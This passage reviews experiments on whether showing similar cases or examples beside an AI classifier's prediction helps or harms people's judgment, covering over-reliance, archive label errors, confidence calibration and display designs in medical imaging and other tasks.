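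A high-quality explanation of a wrong suggestion thus consists of two pictures of the wrong species. These show people clearly which species the model is suggesting, but they can also make its answer look well supported. Casolin and colleagues suspect that this is why people who saw examples abandoned more of their correct answers in the first part of the experiment. They couldn't test this there because only two of the 12 photographs had low-quality examples.

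### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

An experiment with other types of explanation provides better evidence that accurate information can support a wrong prediction. Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. The model suggested one finding per X-ray, and participants said whether it was present. They saw only the suggestion for 20 X-rays, and also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or both for the other 60.

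Three experienced radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can get a high rating even if the model's suggestion is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a lung shadow that the model wrongly attributed to pneumonia.

When the model was wrong but the written explanation was relatively correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9% when an accurate heatmap accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor heatmap accompanied a right one. Accuracy improved when participants saw text and a heatmap together and the correctness of both matched that of the advice. Participants liked the written explanations best, so asking clinicians for their preference wouldn't have revealed the problem.

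Unlike the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, the X-ray experiment included cases with a prediction but no explanation. It therefore shows that a correct explanation can be worse than none when the advice is wrong. But it tested text and heatmaps rather than examples, and it judged correctness differently. Radiologists rated clinical facts, while Morrison and colleagues recorded whether photographs matched the predicted species. The X-ray results make it more plausible that examples have a similar effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

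Incorrect explanations may also harm people's performance after they stop using the AI. Spitzer and colleagues, in *Don't be Fooled*, studied people classifying architectural styles using written explanations. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, incorrect explanations made people perform worse both with the AI and when they later did the task alone. If examples have the same effect, a trainee radiologist who regularly sees badly matched cases could learn a wrong idea of what a disease looks like and make mistakes even without the software.

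### Errors in the archive

Accurate retrieval can't correct a wrong diagnosis in the archive. A closer match may do more harm, because it gives the reader more reason to believe the wrong label. If 5% of an archive's labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a display of six cases will include at least one wrong label about 26% of the time ($1-0.95^6$).

One wrong label among six may not matter much, but errors that follow a pattern are more serious. If the people who labelled the archive often missed mild disease, a patient with mild disease is likely to have several neighbours with the same wrong label. A model that learned from those labels may make the same mistake, so the prediction and the examples would agree.

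*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much expert labels of knee X-rays can differ. The study used 50 X-rays from a public collection, half of them labelled as showing osteoarthritis. A radiologist and two radiology residents graded the images again without seeing the original labels, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Original label | Panel: no osteoarthritis | Panel: indeterminate | Panel: osteoarthritis |
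|---|---|---|---|
| No osteoarthritis (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Osteoarthritis (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The panel confirmed only 22 of the 50 labels, including 6 of the 25 "no osteoarthritis" labels. If retrieval software displayed an image with one of those 25 original labels, the reader could not tell that other experts might disagree with it.

The panel's grades aren't necessarily better than the originals. Before their discussion, the panelists agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18), and on average they gave higher grades than the original readers. The boundary between a normal knee and early osteoarthritis is also particularly hard to judge, so labels for something like a broken bone might be far more reliable.

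Baltay and colleagues also checked whether their model made the same errors as the original readers. The model's output matched the original label on 17 of the 28 images (61%) where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 of the other 22 (82%), so it showed no special tendency to match the disputed labels. This doesn't rule out shared errors in general, because the researchers had chosen the images to include a fixed number of each type of mistake by the model.

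Label errors also affect how much over-reliance a study appears to find. In the same project, 51 secondary-school students judged the 50 X-rays with and without the model, which showed its prediction, a confidence score and a heatmap. Students accepted a wrong prediction in 15.6% of the decisions they made with the model, judged by the original labels. Judged by the panel's grades, the rate was 7.8% of such decisions on the 27 images the panel could classify. About half of this drop came from leaving out the indeterminate images, and the rest from five changed labels.

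For three images, those changes reclassified 101 apparent cases of over-reliance as acceptance of a correct prediction. For the other two, they reclassified 51 apparent cases of justified acceptance as over-reliance.

These five images illustrate a problem for software that shows reviewers retrieved cases, although the students didn't see any. All five knees were originally labeled as free of osteoarthritis, but the panel found it in every one. The model had predicted osteoarthritis for three. Software that relied on the original labels would present those three predictions as past errors, giving reviewers a reason to doubt the model where the panel agreed with it. It would present the other two predictions as successes, although the panel thought the model had missed the disease. A hospital therefore needs to check the archive's labels, especially for borderline cases, before it uses past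 errors to warn reviewers.

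## Do examples bring reviewers' confidence closer to their accuracy?

No experiment on example-based explanations appears to have directly tested whether examples bring reviewers' confidence closer to their accuracy. Several recorded people's confidence, but they mostly averaged the ratings over right and wrong advice, or used scales that don't translate into a chance of being right. Confidence matters because a radiologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis but has doubts may still ask a colleague or order another scan, while one who feels sure will probably move on to the next patient.

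### How to test calibration

A researcher would ask reviewers to rate their confidence from 0% to 100% after every decision, then compare their average confidence with the share of decisions that were correct. The researcher has to make this comparison separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. In the invented study below, two groups of reviewers read the same 100 scans, and only one group sees examples.

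| | Confidence, prediction only | Accuracy, prediction only | Confidence, with examples | Accuracy, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 scans) | 70% | 75% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Model wrong (20 scans) | 60% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| All 100 scans | 68% | 68% | 78% | 78% |

The examples raise confidence by ten points whether the model is right or wrong, but they raise accuracy only when it is right. So on the scans the model got wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 points to 30. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and call both groups perfectly calibrated, because confidence equals accuracy in each group over all 100 scans.

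A finer measure, the expected calibration error, sorts decisions into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of decisions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If every reader gives the average rating for each kind of scan, the error is 8 points with only the prediction and 12 points with examples. But this measure detects the problem only because the readers were a little less sure when the model was wrong. If they had given every scan the same rating, all the decisions would be in one group and the error would be zero.

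Reviewers with good judgment can still show a gap between confidence and accuracy on cases where the model is wrong. Someone who always follows a model that is right 80% of the time, and always reports being 80% sure, is perfectly calibrated overall. On the model's mistakes, this person is still 80% sure but never right, because they can't tell which cases those are. The gap should therefore be compared with that of reviewers who see only the prediction, to find out whether examples widen or narrow it.

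Examples could narrow the gap between reviewers' confidence and their accuracy if people adjusted their confidence by the right amount. Counts published by Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of that amount. Their participants saw two neighbours with true labels and the model's predictions. The model was right in 62.5% of all decisions made with examples. When it had been right on both neighbours, it was right in 93 of 126 decisions (74%), and when it had been wrong on both, it was wrong all 23 times. Seeing the model get both neighbours right therefore justified about 11 percentage points more confidence in its prediction, while seeing it get both wrong justified rejecting the prediction. One participant reported going with the AI when the data was "super consistent". Anyone who always did so when the model was right on both neighbours would have accepted a wrong prediction in about a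 quarter of those decisions.

### Similar confidence, different behaviour

In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale before and after they saw the model's suggestion. The average rating rose by 0.21 points with the suggestion alone, 0.18 with shading, 0.19 with examples and 0.18 with both. So examples did not measurably add to confidence. But people who saw them gave up more correct answers when the model was wrong, apparently without feeling any less sure of their final answers.

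That reading is tentative, because the averages combine photographs where the suggestion was right with photographs where it was wrong. Examples might have raised confidence on one kind and lowered it on the other. The averages are also imprecise. With about 68 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups extends roughly 0.26 points either way, so examples could have doubled the rise in confidence or cancelled it. Confidence also can't be compared directly with accuracy, because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no agreed meaning as a percentage.

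Casolin and colleagues write that examples "can lead to overconfidence in incorrect AI suggestions". Their evidence is that people switched to wrong answers, which is over-reliance. The confidence ratings don't show overconfidence. The researchers deliberately made little use of such ratings, which they consider unreliable and easily swayed by what participants think a researcher wants to hear.

Prinster and colleagues used a better scale in their chest radiograph experiment, asking physicians to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0% to 100%. These ratings didn't detectably differ between physicians shown prototypes and those shown bounding boxes, although those shown boxes were correct more often when the advice was right. If the two groups really were equally confident, one of them must have been worse calibrated on those cases. The article doesn't give the average ratings, so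 we can't tell which.

Physicians were apparently only slightly less confident after wrong advice than after right advice. Across both types of explanation, they were correct in 89% of diagnoses after right advice and 25% after wrong advice. The coefficient for confidence was 0.08, which would be eight percentage points if the researchers put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence would then have fallen by only about eight points while accuracy fell by 64. Physicians who couldn't recognise the wrong advice had little reason to feel less sure, so the small drop in confidence is better evidence of how much the wrong advice looked like right advice than of how well physicians judge.

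### Confidence when radiologists search an archive

Two of the content-based image retrieval studies recorded confidence in enough detail to compare it with accuracy. Böttcher and colleagues used five confidence levels, and Rumberger and colleagues used four. In the table, a reading counts as confident if the reader chose one of the top two levels.

| Study | Confident without search tool | Correct without it | Confident with search tool | Correct with it |
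|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böttcher and colleagues, same scans in both sessions | 9 of 28 | 10 of 28 | 9 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 106 of 144 | 91 of 144 | 112 of 144 | 106 of 144 |

Böttcher and colleagues report in their abstract that confidence rose from 32.2% to 50.0% with the tool but, like their accuracy figures, this compares different patients. On the scans that residents read both with and without the tool, the number of confident readings didn't change, although low-confidence readings fell from 13 to 8. Residents were also just as confident about the other set of patients in the first session with those patients as in the last (14 of 28 both times), which suggests that those patients were easier or that residents felt better when they could choose whether to use the tool. Böttcher and colleagues suspect that compulsory use lowered confidence when the search results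 didn't match the resident's own diagnosis. Lower confidence would be good if the resident's diagnosis was wrong but bad if the search results were wrong.

The eye study by Rumberger and colleagues is more encouraging. With the tool, the share of confident readings rose by about 4 percentage points and the share of correct ones by about 10, so the gap between them narrowed. This is the best available evidence that similar cases might improve calibration, but it is only a hint. Radiologists who agreed "somewhat" that their diagnosis was correct were not giving it a particular probability, and we can't tell from the totals which diagnoses they were confident about.

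Neither study reports whether confidence also rose on wrong diagnoses. Röhrich and colleagues recorded accuracy and reading time but not confidence. In the eye study, the published totals show only that radiologists made between 15 and 53 confident wrong diagnoses without the tool and between 6 and 38 with it, so the number could have fallen sharply or more than doubled. The nine scans on which accuracy was lower with the tool would be the most useful to check, since they are the most likely to have had misleading search results.

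Four experiments recorded confidence while people used examples (Casolin et al., Prinster et al., Böttcher et al. and Rumberger et al.), but none reports a calibration measure.

A news report by DHInsights describes a diagnostic experiment that came closer to testing this. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. People who received explanations often became more confident whether or not the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6% with the answer alone and by 21.1% with the written explanation. The written explanation also often raised confidence, and a calibration test should look for this combination of higher confidence and lower accuracy. But the clearest results are for written explanations, so they don't establish that similar images have the same effect.

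### Calibrated trust in clinical software

Other research concerns calibrated trust in a system, not a reviewer's confidence in a decision. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2022), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision-support software. According to Lu's catalogue entry on the experiment, *Clinical decision support*, practitioners opened a patient's profile, saw the AI's sometimes incorrect recommendation to confirm or reject a prescription, and made their own decision.

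Each practitioner worked with several kinds of explanation. The study used four: example-based, local (reasons for one recommendation), counterfactual and global (how the system works in general). It also included recommendations without any explanation, a baseline that many studies of examples lack. The researchers interviewed the practitioners afterwards.

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh and colleagues found that practitioners' views of how much an explanation helped them calibrate their trust depended on its type and on whether the interface suited the constraints of their job. Prescription checks are often quick, so even a good explanation may be of little use if it takes a long time to read. The researchers also concluded, in the paper's highlights, that explanations can introduce over-reliance, but this conclusion is about explanations in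 general rather than examples specifically.

According to Lu, the experiment measured trust by self-report. If practitioners report more trust after right recommendations than after wrong ones, that suggests good judgment, but it doesn't show how often they confirmed a prescription they should have rejected, or how sure they were when they did.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise researchers for often judging trust calibration by overall trust ratings, detached from evidence of how the system performs. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK each evaluated 15 skin-lesion cases with AI support. The researchers varied what participants learned beforehand, including example-based information and warnings about the system's limitations, to separate the effect of expectations from that of experience. Every participant then saw the same display for each case, with a malignancy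 score, a reliability score and a heatmap. The experiment can therefore test the effect of examples in an introduction to the software, but not the effect of retrieved cases shown beside each prediction.

### Do people do better with the explanations they like?

According to Casolin and colleagues, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) found that people strongly preferred examples to shading laid over the input across several kinds of data, provided that the examples looked similar to the input. A close visual match also makes an example persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

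The bird experiment shows how widely people's preferences and performance can differ. Casolin and colleagues chose their neighbours with ExMatchina, the tool from the study by Jeyakumar's team, and compared them with the same sort of shading. Participants in the earlier study had strongly preferred examples chosen this way, but those in the bird experiment abandoned more of their correct answers after wrong advice when they saw such examples. The tasks and participants were different, but a designer who relied on the preference study would have had no warning of this problem.

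Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI system. Performance on a proxy task, such as guessing what the system would output, did not predict it either. The bird experiment fits these findings, since examples helped people guess the model's wrong suggestions but not reject them.

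Ratings mislead partly because people tend to prefer explanations that take less effort. In interviews after Chen and colleagues' experiment, some participants said that highlighted words guided their attention or helped them scan a biography faster. They didn't seem to notice that the highlighting could also keep them from forming their own opinion. Those who preferred examples liked being able to compare cases, and several said that the model's successes or failures on the neighbours affected their confidence in it. Chen and colleagues think examples encouraged deeper and more independent reasoning but also felt slower and more demanding.

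Most of the participants who preferred feature-based explanations were more accurate with examples, so letting these participants choose would have given most of them the type of explanation they were less accurate with. This doesn't mean that people tend to prefer the type that helps them less. Participants as a whole were more accurate with examples, so most people in any subgroup would probably have been too.

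Professionals' usefulness ratings have similar limits. Prinster and colleagues asked physicians whether each piece of advice was useful and whether they would consult the assistant again, and combined the answers into a score from −4 to 4. The score didn't detectably depend on the type of explanation. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, so they had some sense of which advice was bad. The difference was only 0.39 points among the other physicians.

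In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, the expert radiologist rated the search tool as relevant to the diagnosis in 27 of 28 cases, meaning that it had helped with the decision or raised confidence. But the tool's top result shared a visual pattern with the area the expert had outlined in only 16 of the 24 cases with lung disease. The other four patients had normal lungs, and the archive contained no normal scans, so the tool could not have retrieved a case with the right diagnosis for them. The expert must still have rated it relevant for at least three of the four. Seeing examples of disease may have helped the expert rule it out, or may only have been reassuring, and the relevance rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

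## Which ways of showing examples reduce over-trust?

In one experiment, people accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw examples from several likely classes instead of only the predicted one, but they also rejected more correct predictions. The evidence that other designs reduce over-reliance is weaker, because researchers measured only overall accuracy for some and tested others without showing people a prediction.

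### When do people bother to check?

An explanation can expose a mistake only if someone checks it, and checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. Accepting the model's answer takes almost no effort, so people will often accept it if checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task themselves.

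The researchers tested this idea in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

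The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no measurable difference in the smaller ones, where people had less trouble finding the exit themselves. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't measurably help in mazes of any size, because people still had to trace the route. But when the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

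Examples rarely expose a mistake as plainly as a path drawn through a maze, where a wrong path has to cross a wall. If a model mistakes a scar for cancer and shows two confirmed cancers as similar cases, nothing in those examples is false. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves caution that contrastive examples don't necessarily show a user whether a prediction is true.

### Examples from several likely classes

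If every example comes from the predicted class, people may not realise that another class looks almost the same. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues showed the nearest training image from each of the five classes that a classifier ranked most probable. When the classifier labels a bird a Caspian tern, the viewer sees one Caspian tern and four other species that the bird might be.

This can help people recognise the right answer only if it is among the five, which it usually is. The published accuracy figures imply that when the original classifier's first choice was wrong, the right species was among its next four choices about 82% of the time.

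The researchers tested the design on 60 volunteers from their institution, who each accepted or rejected 30 bird labels. Both groups saw five pictures, so any difference came from the choice of pictures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates. $d'$ measures how well people told right labels from wrong ones.

| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example of each of five likely species |
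|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| $d'$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy if 88.6% of labels were right | 83% | 76% |

People rejected more than twice as many wrong labels when they saw several species. This was partly because they became more suspicious of every label, but the higher $d'$ suggests they also got somewhat better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

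About half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, but the classifier was right on 88.6% of the full test set. At that accuracy, people who saw several species would catch about 31 more mistakes per 1,000 labels, but would also reject about 99 more correct labels. Showing several species would be worthwhile only if missing a mistake were at least three times as bad as rejecting a correct label. If the two errors were equally bad, it would be worthwhile only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time.

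The experiment had no group that saw only the model's prediction, so it can't show whether examples of several species are better than no examples or just less harmful than five examples of the predicted species. In a 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers, people who saw bird labels without an explanation were right 65.5% of the time, about the same as people who saw several species here. This comparison is rough because the images and the classifier's mistakes were different.

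The researchers also applied their method to photographs of cars and dogs, but did not test people on them. A second network compared each new image with the nearest example from each likely class, then re-ranked the classes accordingly. This raised the best classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% on birds, from 89.7% to 91.1% on cars and from 85.8% to 86.3% on dogs. Re-ranking took about seven times as much computing time, but it removes some mistakes before a reviewer sees them.

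### Using examples to introduce people to a system

Reviewers could also study examples to learn where a model is reliable. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* with 16 therapists, who assessed videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. A neural network also rated the quality of each movement.

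The example-based explanation was an interactive map of similar cases. Therapists could click on a case to see the patient, and hover over it to see the patient's condition, how well the model had performed and how much therapists had agreed on the rating. Showing the level of agreement is unusual and useful, because it lets therapists see when a case's label is open to dispute.

Each therapist used two versions of the system, one with only feature-based explanations and one that also showed the examples. With each version, they assessed eight videos before and after seeing the model's output, which was wrong for four of them. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.

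| | Features only | Features and examples |
|---|---|---|
| F1 before and after a wrong output | 79 and 68 | 86 and 79 |
| F1 before and after a right output | 84 and 88 | 87 and 88 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all decisions | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Average time per assessment | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |

Wrong outputs lowered therapists' scores by 7 points with the examples and by 11 without them. This is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the examples improved reliance on the AI. Therapists also gained less from right outputs when they had the examples (1 point instead of 4), so they may have followed the model less overall. They had also scored 7 points higher on the cases with wrong outputs before they saw any output, which suggests that those cases were easier for them.

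The acceptance rates differed by only 0.7 percentage points, or about one of the 128 decisions that therapists made with each version. The paper's discussion reports a 2.7% increase in right decisions, but its table shows a rise from 88.9% to 89.6%. Therapists rejected about nine in ten wrong outputs with either version, so there was little over-reliance for the examples to reduce.

The shorter assessment time suggests that examples don't have to slow people down on every case. But the system timed therapists from reviewing the video to submitting a rating, which may leave out some of the time they spent exploring the examples.

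### Similar cases for each diagnosis, without a verdict

If software shows reviewers similar cases without giving a verdict, they have no wrong verdict to accept. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues tested this approach in *Never tell me the odds* with 16 orthopaedists, who looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. Each doctor first recorded a diagnosis. The software then showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that didn't, and the doctor could change the diagnosis.

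Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. The published rates imply the following split between specialists and residents.

| | Diagnoses | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 residents | 108 | 1 | 3 |

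Residents rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, but none of them became more accurate. The numbers are too small to show that similar cases harm residents, but the result is another reason not to judge a design by how much people like it.

The doctors gave up only 5 of their 227 correct first answers, but we can't compare this directly with an RSR, because they never received wrong advice. They also corrected only 11 of 61 wrong first answers. The display may have encouraged them to keep their first answer, since two of the three cases always supported it. For example, a doctor who wrongly saw a fracture would be shown two fractures and one healthy spine. When confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell, and most of those increases must have occurred without a change of diagnosis.

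Similar cases can also mislead when shown without a verdict. One test X-ray showed a hard-to-see fracture, but the closest matches were healthy spines. Another showed a healthy spine, but the closest match had a fracture. Cabitza and colleagues consider the first kind of error more serious because a patient with a missed fracture may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan that settles the question.

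Withholding the verdict also loses the benefit of a good model. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, doctors became much more accurate when they saw the network's probabilities, but not when they saw similar images of every diagnosis. Withholding the verdict therefore makes most sense when the model isn't much more accurate than the people using it, or when a wrong verdict would be particularly harmful.

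### Cases that look similar to people

A network may consider two images similar when people don't. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to correct this by training the search on human judgments. They showed people a reference image $r$ and two others, and asked which looked more like it. They collected 4,000 such judgments on butterflies and moths and 2,000 on chest X-rays, then trained a network to reduce two penalties at once:

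$$\lambda\,L_{\text{labels}}+(1-\lambda)\sum \max\bigl(0,\; d(r,a)-d(r,b)+1\bigr)$$

The first penalty, $L_{\text{labels}}$, is for misclassifying images. The second uses the network's distances $d$ and applies unless $b$, the image people rejected, is at least 1 further from the reference than $a$, the image they chose. For example, if $a$ is at distance 2 and $b$ at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the two penalties equal weight.

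In a test of the search, lay people classified images with the help of one example from each of the two classes. They did not see the model's prediction.

| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, network trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
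| Nearest from predicted class and furthest from the other, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from predicted class and furthest from the other, network trained on human judgments | 97.8% | 90.0% |

When the ordinary network chose the nearest examples, people did no better on X-rays than with random examples, and considerably worse on butterflies and moths. When the new network chose them, people did much better on both tasks. If a search returns cases that people don't see as similar, showing more of them is unlikely to help.

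The last two rows show why these gains don't establish that the new search reduces over-reliance. The displays in those rows were designed to steer people towards the model's prediction. People scored highest with them because the basic classifiers were right on more than 97% of images. When a prediction was wrong, these displays would show the most convincing example of the wrong class beside the least convincing example of the right one. A radiologist whose model had mistaken a scar for cancer would see the most similar cancer image and the least similar scar image. Liu and colleagues used this design only to test their network, and warn that it is likely to cause over-reliance.

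Even without this trick, examples that people find more similar could make a wrong prediction more convincing. Showing the nearest case from each class, as in the second and third rows, is safer. The researchers tested this only for overall accuracy, so we don't know how people would respond to it when the prediction is wrong.

### Adjusting a similar case one step at a time

With tabular data, software can show how each difference between two cases affects the prediction. Zhang and colleagues borrowed this idea from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the price of a similar one for the differences. In one example, the software reduces the living area of a comparable house from 1,180 to 910 square feet, which lowers its price by $76,800. It then improves its condition by one grade, which adds $2,800, and continues until the two houses match.

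The software calculates these adjustments by following the model's predictions. In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries using comparable cases shown in one of four ways: alone, with a regression formula, with simple linear adjustments, or with step-by-step adjustments. The researchers measured accuracy against the true price or salary, not the model's output, so the experiment tested whether people made better estimates, not only whether they understood the model.

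People who saw the step-by-step adjustments made the most accurate estimates. They also gave the narrowest ranges when asked for an interval they were 90% sure contained the true value. But the researchers didn't report separate results for cases where the model was badly wrong, which would reveal over-reliance.

One concern is that the adjustments follow the model, so the adjusted prices tend to move towards its prediction. If the model overvalues houses near the city centre, it can push the price of every comparable in the same direction. In an earlier study with 25 people, one participant said that the small differences between adjusted prices made them more confident. However, the prices may have been similar only because the model is consistent.

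The display also showed the model's error on each comparable house, which some participants found useful. One raised their estimate above the model's prediction because the model had priced all the comparable houses too low. Others found the full list of steps overwhelming. One stopped opening it after a few cases because they had come to trust the adjusted prices, so they were unlikely to notice a later mistake.

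### Are two labelled cases easier to check than a page of thumbnails?

Looking at examples takes time on every case, but it pays off only when they expose a mistake. If each check takes $t$ seconds, the model is wrong on a share $q$ of cases, and the examples expose a share $h$ of its mistakes, then the time needed to catch one mistake is

$$T=\frac{t}{q\,h}.$$

In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, participants took about 12 seconds longer to diagnose each skin image when shown 28 similar images than when shown the network's probabilities. If checking the similar images took 12 seconds and exposed half the mistakes of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, catching one mistake would take four minutes on average. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, it would take 40 minutes, and many reviewers would reasonably stop looking.

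Two cases with their true labels and the model's predictions are probably quicker to check. The reviewer can see whether the model got them wrong without judging resemblance, much as a blue path shows where a route crosses a wall. If each check took 3 seconds and exposed 30% of the mistakes, the reviewer would need 100 seconds to catch one mistake by the model that is wrong 10% of the time. That is less than half the time needed with the thumbnails, although the reviewer would catch fewer mistakes in total.

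The number of cases matters less than what the reviewer has to do with them. Participants in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues saw only two neighbours, without labels, and abandoned more correct answers than people who saw no examples. More cases don't necessarily help. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people's errors fell when they saw two comparables instead of one, but rose again when they saw four instead of three.

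Every wrong blue path crossed a wall, but many wrong predictions come with neighbours that the model got right. The labels on those neighbours are just as quick to read, and they can wrongly reassure the reviewer. None of these experiments varied both the number of cases and their labels while measuring how often people accepted wrong predictions, so the advantage of two labelled cases remains a plausible guess.

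Software could reduce the effort further by checking the labels and alerting the reviewer only when they contradict the prediction. In the earlier invented case of 2,000 scans, the neighbours' labels contradicted the model's prediction on 175, and the model was wrong on 90 of those. At 12 seconds each, a radiologist could look at the examples for all 175 in 35 minutes, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for the full set. But the radiologist would get no alert for the other 210 wrong predictions, and might take that as a sign that they were right.
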